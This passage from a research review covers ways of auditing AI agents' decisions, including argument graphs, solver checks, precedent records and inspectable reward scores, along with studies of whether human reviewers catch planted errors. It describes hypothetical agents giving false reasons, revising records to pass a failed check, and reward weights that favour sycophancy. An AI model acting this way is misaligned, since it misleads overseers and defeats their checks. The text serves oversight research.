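Now suppose the emotional appeal of the unverified request leads a model to set the starting score at 0.6. The final score is 0.57 and the agent releases the address, although every argument has the same score as before and the arguments against release are stronger. The graph contains no reason for the 0.6. An auditor should therefore recalculate each decision with a neutral starting score and list the decisions that change.

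#### A rule or a reader for the graph

Han and colleagues also gave DeepSeek the finished graphs, including all the scores and the starting score, and let it choose the answer. Its accuracy was 75.1%, compared with 78.4% for the rule applied to the same graphs. Letting the model decide is also less transparent, though a company might prefer it because a model can allow for flaws in a badly built graph.

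For checking facts, the researchers used the graph only as advice. If two pieces of evidence conflicted, the more credible one attacked the other, and a model answered after seeing which pieces the graph accepted. On one set of questions, showing the model both the accepted pieces and the credibility scores raised accuracy from 78.2% to 80.3%, but showing it only the accepted pieces lowered accuracy to 76.7%. With ten pieces of evidence per question, the graph accepted all of them in 73% to 94% of cases, depending on the question set. In those cases the graph ruled out no evidence, so an auditor who saw it beside the answer could easily overestimate its contribution.

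### A solver checks, a model writes the judgment

In a formal check, the model keeps the decision but cannot freely contradict the rules. L4L, a system for Chinese criminal law that Chen, Cai and colleagues (2025) present in *Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning*, is one of the more elaborate examples:

1. Language models translate the criminal code into formulas in advance, and the researchers test these on real cases with known outcomes.
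2. Two models read a new case and extract its facts. One has instructions to seek a conviction and the other an acquittal.
3. Another model translates the extracted facts into formulas.
4. A solver works out which articles and clauses could apply, and so which range of sentences is lawful.
5. A "judge" model receives the solver's results along with official interpretations and similar past cases. It writes the verdict, the sentence and the justification.

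Chen and colleagues state that L4L does not show the solver's results directly to end users. Users instead read a judgment, written by a language model, that refers to facts and articles the solver used. But they can't tell from the text which statements the solver's results support and which the language model added.

In their example, a man sells a small amount of MDMA and later turns himself in. The solver applies the lowest sentencing range, up to three years in prison. A model given only a prompt gave a sentence of two years, while L4L gave about one, close to the real sentence. The solver would have accepted either, since both are within the range. It confirmed that the rule on voluntary surrender applied but did not calculate how many months to take off for it. The judge model set that reduction with similar cases in its prompt. Yao and colleagues' results suggest that the recorded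 outcomes of such cases can strongly influence a model.

The example also shows how a factual error could go undetected. The case summary mentions 10 grams of MDMA, but both models recorded a net weight of 6 grams. The difference may have a good explanation, such as packaging, and both amounts are below the 20-gram threshold for the next range. But if the recorded weight was wrong, the solver could not have detected it, because the two opposing models gave it the same number.

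The first version of the paper, which called the system L4M, reports that the system's sentences were wrong by 17.3 months on average, compared with 24.7 months for GPT-4o alone and 25.3 months for L4M without its solver. The solver therefore seems to help considerably, although Claude 4 Sonnet did slightly better without one, at 16.0 months.

The same tests measured how many sentences were consistent with the facts and the chosen articles and fell within the legal range. L4M's sentences met these conditions 94.1% of the time, so about one in 17 failed the solver's own standard. OpenAI's o4-mini reached 94.0% without a solver. The company should therefore run the check on the final decision as well as on the materials that the model uses to write it.

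#### When a decision fails the check

If the solver finds a contradiction, L4L sends it back to the model that wrote the formulas, which revises them. This repeats until the solver finds a consistent result or no articles are left to try. Revision can fix mistakes, but if the office agent is allowed to revise its record after failing the precedent check, it could remove w3 and release the address anyway. The company should let the agent change its decision after a failed check, but not the factor labels, and should log every attempt.

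*Which Changes Matter?* (2026) describes a related system, LexGuard, that bases its final judgment on a solver's result, not directly on a model's text. A reader can trace the outcome to specific legal rules. But two opposing models still supply the facts, and the solver can detect a false fact only if it conflicts with something else.

The code for a solver can also be wrong. In their study of confidentiality agreements, Wang and colleagues found errors in about a quarter of the solver programs written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the five models at this task. They warn that people may trust such results too much because they look formal.

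### Checking a public agency's explanation

A formal check doesn't need access to the system that made the decision. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2026) checks the letters that explain decisions on CalFresh, California's food assistance programme. These letters are often the only explanation applicants receive.

A language model translates the CalFresh regulations into rules and, separately, the explanation in each letter. A solver then tests whether the explanation, the outcome and the rules are consistent. In one case, the agency ended a person's benefits because their monthly income, recorded at the hearing as $2,678.41, was above the $2,082 limit for a single person. The solver found no contradiction. When the researchers changed the outcome to "eligible" but kept the explanation, the solver found a contradiction and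 identified the income rule involved.

They did the same with 50 appeal cases, using each once with its original outcome and once with the outcome reversed. The solver gave the expected result 97.7% of the time. It identified the rule involved less precisely, scoring between 0.51 and 0.83 (where 1 is perfect) depending on the kind of eligibility rule.

Reversing the outcome produces an obvious contradiction, though, and a real mistake is more likely to be a miscounted income or an overlooked exemption. The same model translated the regulations and the letters, so if it misread a term the same way both times, the translations would still agree. As Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla note, the solver checks the justification and not whether the person was eligible, so someone whose letter passes may still have a good case for an appeal.

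The office could use this kind of check to review the agent's messages. If the agent tells a team leader that it is withholding an address because he is unverified, but the log-in data shows that he is verified, the message fails the check regardless of what actually led to the decision.

### Precedents with a recognised author

*Precedent-Based Professional Role Ethics for AI Decision Analysis* (Rauch, 2025) describes ProEthica, a system meant to help engineers with ethical questions. ProEthica searches past cases from the ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers, using both text similarity and a structured vocabulary of engineering ethics. With these precedents in its prompt, a language model writes an analysis that sets out the facts, issues, rules, reasoning and conclusion. The system then formally checks the analysis against constraints derived from professional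 standards.

These precedents have more authority than an agent's own past decisions because a recognised professional body decided them. The search doesn't depend on wording alone, so it might find a relevant case whose story is very different. But ProEthica is still under development, and Rauch reports only that early tests found relevant precedents and produced analyses in line with engineering ethics, without giving figures. A complete set of headings doesn't show that the reasoning led to the conclusion. Reversing the outcomes of the retrieved cases would be a good test of whether the model follows the board's rulings or merely cites them.

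### Training on an inspectable score

A company can try to make the agent's training easier to inspect, instead of controlling individual decisions. Developers often train models using a reward model, which gives each answer a single score. That score combines many considerations, so it is hard to see how much each one counts.

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, split the score into parts. They used a language model to turn Anthropic's constitution for Claude into 329 criteria, such as whether an answer overstates its certainty or helps someone do harm. Like a factor, each criterion describes one behaviour and runs in one direction, so overly harsh and overly soft feedback are separate criteria. They used the 89 most relevant in their experiments.

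They then trained three small open models in three steps:

1. Each model scored a set of answers on every criterion and ranked them overall, using the constitution as a guide. The researchers found the weights that best predicted these rankings.
2. They changed one or two of the weights and used the new total to pick the best answer to each prompt from a fixed set.
3. They trained the model to imitate the answers they had picked.

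Raising the weight on helpfulness made the trained models more helpful but also more harmful, including on kinds of harmful request not in the training data. A company can therefore adjust the weight to choose a balance between the two values without collecting new judgments. Changing the weights for political arguments had little effect on harmfulness, but raising the weight on helpfulness also made some models' answers more liberal, so the controls were not completely separate.

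Looking at the weights can reveal a problem before training. One model's weights rewarded sycophancy, although the constitution discourages it. Because sycophancy had its own weight, the researchers could see this and turn the reward into a penalty. After training, the models' ratings of a text depended much less on whether the user claimed to like it.

Leaving something out of the criteria can also limit bias. The researchers added gender bias to the rankings for a job recommendation task. Ordinary reward models passed much of this bias on to the trained model, but the criteria-based score passed on little. It could measure whether an answer treated men and women differently but not which group benefited, so it could not directly reward stereotypes.

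A company training the office agent could raise the weight on verifying requesters, and an auditor could read that weight to see what the training rewarded. But the score is not used once the agent is at work. If the agent later sends an address to an unverified account, the auditor can't tell why from the weights, and nothing in the training requires the decision to agree with precedent 2.

The score also depends on a language model's judgment of each criterion. Gaebler and colleagues found that even a large penalty left some sycophancy, partly because the scoring was imprecise. The company also can't control behaviour that no criterion covers, much like a missing factor. The researchers only chose among existing answers, so it's unclear whether a model trained directly to maximise the score would learn to exploit it.

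### Where an unexplained judgment can still enter

In each design, a language model makes some judgment that the visible record does not explain. The designs differ in where the model makes that judgment and in how easily an auditor can test it.

| Design | Where an unexplained judgment can enter | A test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Precedents in the prompt | How the model uses the facts and outcomes of past cases | Reverse or hide the outcomes |
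| Formal decision | Factor labels, argument scores and the starting score | Label the request again, and recalculate with a neutral start |
| Formal check | Choices that the rules leave open, and text written after the check | Check the final decision, and count how many alternatives would also have passed |
| Inspectable score | The scoring of each criterion, and every decision after training | Run the trained agent on new requests |

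When a formal rule determines the decision, the model exercises judgment in the fewest places, especially if the rule uses yes-or-no labels that a reviewer can check. Scores add more places for judgment, and a starting score based on the whole request can again hide all the judgments that the graph was supposed to make explicit.

A formal check is easier to add to an existing agent, but its value depends on how often it could reject a decision. In the 33 office situations that the precedents do not settle, the agent would pass whether it released the address or withheld it. A log that records only "passed" would make those decisions look as well founded as the 16 that the precedents settle.

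The company could combine the designs. In settled situations, a program could decide by applying the precedents, with a model supplying only the labels. In open situations, the agent could draft a decision after reading the closest precedents and send it to a reviewer. The record of that decision should include the cases the agent saw, so that the person whose address is at stake can challenge how they were chosen.

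## Whether human overseers decide better with these accounts

Sending an agent's open cases to a reviewer protects people only if the reviewer notices the bad decisions. An account of the decision should help, whether a trace, an argument graph or a factor record that cites precedents. Researchers have begun to test such accounts on people, though mostly with puzzles and exam questions.

### What better oversight would mean

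People's opinions of an explanation are a poor guide to whether it helps them. Sun's 2026 thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, separates how understandable an explanation seems from its utility, meaning whether it helps someone reach a goal such as a more accurate decision. Many studies measure only the first. In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025), medical users rated explanations for plausibility and completeness, but those ratings don't show whether the users would have caught a wrong diagnosis.

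A company could measure utility with four numbers:

- the share of bad decisions that reviewers catch
- the share of good decisions that they block
- how many later cases a successful challenge corrects, and how many it spoils
- how closely reviewers' confidence matches their accuracy

The first two should be considered together, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every bad decision. Overall accuracy can hide poor results on both, just as it can hide a labelling model's failure on a rare factor. To measure the third, the company can apply a reviewer's correction and rerun the agent on related requests that the reviewer has not seen. For the fourth, reviewers who say they are 90% sure should be right about 90% of the time.

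### Agreeing with the decision or with the reasons

A reviewer may also judge an account by whether she agrees with it. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, studied how people choose between AI advisers that share their preferred decision, their reasons, or both. The 121 participants filled in a questionnaire about their values and then read eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a friend's birthday party or prepare for a presentation at work. Suppose someone's answers ranked caring for people close to them above achievement, which favours the party. The three advisers would then reply as follows:

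| Adviser shares | Recommendation | Reason | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision and reasons | Go to the party | Being there shows care | 31% |
| Decision only | Go to the party | It strengthens your reputation | 29% |
| Reasons only | Stay home | Caring also means not overextending yourself | 40% |

Participants most often said they would ask the adviser that shared their reasons but recommended the other option. Between the two advisers that recommended the same decision, sharing the participant's reasons made no detectable difference (31% against 29%), so the result doesn't establish that people care more about reasons than decisions. The study also had no adviser that differed from participants on both reasons and decision, so participants may have liked hearing the case for the other option. And because the researchers inferred each participant's preferred decision from the questionnaire,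 some participants may have actually agreed with the adviser that recommended the other option.

The preference did not last when participants considered giving the advisers new tasks, such as answering a hostile comment or screening job candidates. The gap between the first and third advisers shifted by 12.9 percentage points towards the first, and no adviser was clearly ahead. Participants rejected all three advisers in 12% of choices about whom to consult, 27% about who should draft a message, and 38% about who should act for them. The tasks for consulting and acting were the same, so participants were evidently more willing to hear an adviser's reasoning than to let it act.

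The choices were hypothetical, and nobody had to spot a mistake. Still, an office agent could write thoughtfully about a colleague's privacy and then release her address, and a reviewer who cares about privacy might judge that account too favorably.

An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers did measure whether people spot mistakes. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people one moral scenario each, with a picture, a model's verdict and its reasoning trace. The researchers had planted an error in some of the traces.

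| Trace | Readers who reported an error | Average trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing a step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Containing a contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Containing an invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Missing steps were the hardest errors to notice and the most common in traces that six models wrote with no planted errors. Readers who missed an error trusted the model almost as much (3.12) as those who had read a sound trace. Readers who agreed with the verdict tended to report fewer errors. Agreement may make people less careful, but noticing an error could equally make them disagree. The effect of tone is clearer because the researchers assigned tone at random. Readers reported errors less often when the trace sounded confident (40.5%) than when its wording was neutral (47.0%), but they trusted the model equally in both cases.

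### Traces, graphs and past cases in experiments

People sometimes have to judge an answer they can't work out themselves. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) simulated this with hard science and mathematics questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each of five groups of 25 people judged eight AI answers, half of them wrong.

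| Shown with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.8% | 39.6% |
| Reasoning trace | 46.0% | 25.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 49.0% | 34.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 42.0% | 26.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 53.1% | 32.3% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces make people accept answers whether or not they are right. The table only partly supports this. People who saw a trace accepted more right answers than those who saw only the answer, but no more wrong ones. People who saw the argument for the answer accepted slightly more wrong ones. Those who saw arguments for and against accepted the fewest wrong answers, but each percentage comes from only about 100 judgments, so a difference of seven points between two groups could easily be chance.

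The best account also depends on how often the agent is wrong. Suppose these rates carried over to an office where 50 of 1,000 decisions are bad. Reviewers with traces would catch 23 of the bad decisions and block 238 good ones. Reviewers with arguments for and against would catch 27 and block 307. Whether catching four more bad decisions justifies blocking 69 more good ones depends on how much harm each error does. Wrongly disclosing an address, for example, may be much worse than delaying its release.

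Argument graphs have helped people find errors in some tasks and hindered them in others. In *Graphionale*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) showed 204 people a model's reasoning either as an argument graph or as text with the same content. On verbal logic puzzles, people with graphs followed wrong reasoning 14.4 percentage points less often. This benefit appeared only on hard puzzles, where the difference was 19.9 points, and seemed concentrated among people who enjoy effortful thinking. On visual puzzles, people with graphs rejected correct reasoning 18.6 points more often and corrected fewer errors.

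Participants found the graphs less satisfying on verbal puzzles, where the graphs helped, and more satisfying on visual puzzles, where the graphs did harm. An audit record is more like the verbal puzzles, but Wang and colleagues caution that they did not test value-laden tradeoffs.

Some of the benefit may come from a clearer layout. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked 125 people to find planted errors in solutions to school mathematics problems. Participants caught 73.5% of the errors with an ordinary trace, 80.6% when the text appeared one step at a time with coloured highlights, and 85.6% with an interactive graph, so more than half of the improvement didn't require a graph. Nine in ten of the solutions in the researchers' collection contained an error, so the study shows little about how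 often people would block good decisions.

Which past cases reviewers see can affect how well they spot errors. Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, asked 98 people to judge whether a program had correctly identified handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script. One group saw the stored digits most similar to the new one, and the other saw typical examples of the digit the program had chosen. The second group was better at recognising wrong answers, rating them 2.49 out of 5 for correctness, compared with 2.83 in the first group. Both groups rated correct answers about the same. If the office agent always cites the closest precedent, its reviewers may not notice that the new request is unlike most requests the company has approved.

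*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes earlier human research on two datasets, in which showing similar examples was the only kind of explanation that improved people's performance. But these examples were weaker than precedents, because they had outcomes but no stated reasons, and nobody had to follow them.

Studies of written explanations in general have also had mixed results. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%, although the true effect could be close to zero, and there was no measurable drop in how often people overrode wrong advice. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people followed an AI's predictions more often when they read a neutral explanation, but their accuracy did not change. None of these experiments directly compares a trace, an argument graph and a record that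 cites precedents.

### Why structure could help

A structured account can show someone where to object. *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation* (2026) proposes explaining a result by listing the changes in argument strength that would reverse it. In the earlier office graph, safety (r1, at 0.8) narrowly outweighed the sensitivity of the address (w1, at 0.5) and the colleague's request for privacy (w2, at 0.4). The agent would have withheld the address if r1 had been 0.7 or lower, w1 about 0.67 or higher, or w2 0.6 or higher. The colleague can see that r1 needs the smallest change, and argue that two days of silence do not justify a score of 0.8. Yin and colleagues similarly calculate how sensitive a result is to each link in a graph, but they did not test whether this helps people.

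A catalogue of factors might also help reviewers notice what is missing. In *Critical or Compliant?*, model checkers found 31% of the missing steps when asked generally to find errors, and 79% when the prompt listed error types. They wrongly flagged 20% of sound traces in both cases. With a prompt aimed specifically at missing steps, they found 90% but wrongly flagged half of the sound traces. These checkers were models, and a list of error types is less specific than a list of factors. But the result suggests that a reviewer who sees "unverified requester: no" is more likely to check the log-in data than one whose trace never mentions verification.

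People are fairly good at spotting contradictions within a single text, but a reviewer can't notice that today's decision contradicts one from last March unless something brings the two together. The precedent check does this reliably if the labels are right. Chen and Zhang add that when two people disagree about a case, comparing the precedents each relied on can show why.

### Why structure could mislead

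The precedent check is only as reliable as the labels, and a neat record may discourage people from checking them. If the agent leaves out w3 (unverified), a reviewer who compares the record with precedent 1 will find that it fits. The reviewer would have to check the log-in data to see the mistake.

The word "precedent" may make this worse by suggesting the authority of a court ruling. Before a judge's ruling becomes a precedent, lawyers for both sides have usually argued the case, and the loser may be able to appeal. An office precedent could be one reviewer's quick decision. None of the experiments above tested whether citing a precedent makes people less careful, but Palod and colleagues' results give reason for concern. Participants who found a reasoning trace helpful judged 86.7% of the answers to be correct, when only half were. Those who did not find it helpful accepted far fewer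 answers and were right more often (66.7% against 55.8%). If people react to factor records the same way, the reviewers who like them most may miss the most errors.

### Judges rationalise too

The same suspicion applies to courts. American legal realists of the 1920s and 1930s argued that judges often reach a result first and look for reasons afterwards. If they were right, a published opinion may be no more faithful to the judge's actual reasoning than an agent's explanation is to its own, and it seems unfair to demand more of the agent.

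One reply is that a judge's public reasons bind later decisions whether or not the judge was sincere. The same can happen in an office, as in the earlier example where the agent released an address because the requester was a director but gave safety as its reason. If the company adopts that decision as a precedent, the agent must also release the address to a junior employee with the same safety concern, unless a new factor weighs against it. The director then loses some of the advantage of rank, even though the agent's stated reason was false.

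But courts have people who enforce this. A losing party's lawyer has a strong incentive to find a contrary precedent, while the colleague whose address the agent released may never hear about it. Judges also know that other judges will read their opinions and may reverse them. No one holds an agent to its stated reason in its next decision unless the company runs the precedent check or has a reviewer compare the cases. Even then, the reason constrains the agent only in the situations it covers, and rank could still influence the decision in others.

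A binding reason can therefore be a useful rule even if it doesn't truly explain the agent's decision. Such a rule may be enough for a junior employee who wants equal treatment, but not for an auditor who wants to predict what the agent will do in an open case, because the agent may still be responding to rank.

### A trial with planted errors

A company could test whether these records help its own reviewers by randomly assigning the reviewers to four groups. All four groups would see the request, the log-in data, the agent's decision, the company's precedents, and two other decisions the agent made in the same situation. The first group would see nothing more. The second would also see the agent's trace, the third would also see a factor record that cites precedents, and the fourth would see both the trace and the factor record.

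Each reviewer judges 36 decisions, of which 24 are sound and 12 contain a planted error, four of each kind:

| Error in | Example | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| A label | The agent treats an unverified requester as verified and releases the address | The log-in data |
| The stated reason | The agent gives a director an address because the job requires it (r2), but refused two junior employees whose jobs required one too | The two other decisions |
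| The outcome | The agent recognises that the requester is unverified and has only a safety concern, but releases the address anyway | Precedent 2 |

The same errors have to appear in every format. For instance, if the record wrongly marks the requester as verified, the trace has to contain the same error. The researchers should also confirm each false reason by rerunning the request with only the requester's rank changed.

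Reviewers first read the request and note what they would decide. They then see the agent's decision and any account of it, approve or block the decision, mark anything they think is wrong, and state how confident they are. The researchers can use the first answer to test whether reviewers miss more errors when they agree with the agent's decision. When an account gives a false reason, the main measure is whether reviewers mark that reason, because the decision itself may be acceptable.

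Suppose reviewers with traces catch 40% of label errors, close to the share of readers who noticed missing steps in *Critical or Compliant?*, and the company wants to detect an improvement to 55%. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual significance level, each group in the trial needs about 170 independent judgments. But each reviewer judges four label errors, and one person's judgments tend to resemble each other. If their correlation is 0.2, the requirement rises by a factor of 1 + (3 × 0.2) = 1.6, to 272 judgments per group. Each group then needs 68 reviewers, and the four groups together need 272. A smaller company could pool its reviewers with those of other firms.

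To test for borrowed authority, the researchers can vary the citations in the third group. The record cites a real precedent that does not apply for half of the flawed decisions, chosen at random for each reviewer, and no precedent for the rest. Since the cited precedent gives no valid support for the decision, any difference in approval comes from the citation's apparent authority.

Afterwards, the company applies each reviewer's corrections. The second group corrects the agent with written instructions, the third with changes to the case base, and the fourth with either. The company then reruns the agent on 20 related requests and counts how many bad decisions each correction fixes and how many good ones it spoils.

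Several results would show false legibility:

- Reviewers with factor records are more confident than those without, but catch no more errors.
- They catch more outcome errors than reviewers with traces but fewer label errors, which would suggest that they compare the record with the precedents and not with the request.
- They approve more flawed decisions when the record cites a precedent that doesn't apply.
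- Reviewers who see both accounts are surer than those who see one, but no better at finding what is wrong.

The records would be justified only if they helped people catch more false labels and false reasons without blocking many more sound decisions. Catching more outcome errors would not be enough, because a program can find those without a reviewer. The company should then recalculate the results for the agent's real error rate, since a third of the decisions in the trial are flawed and reviewers may be less alert when errors are rare.
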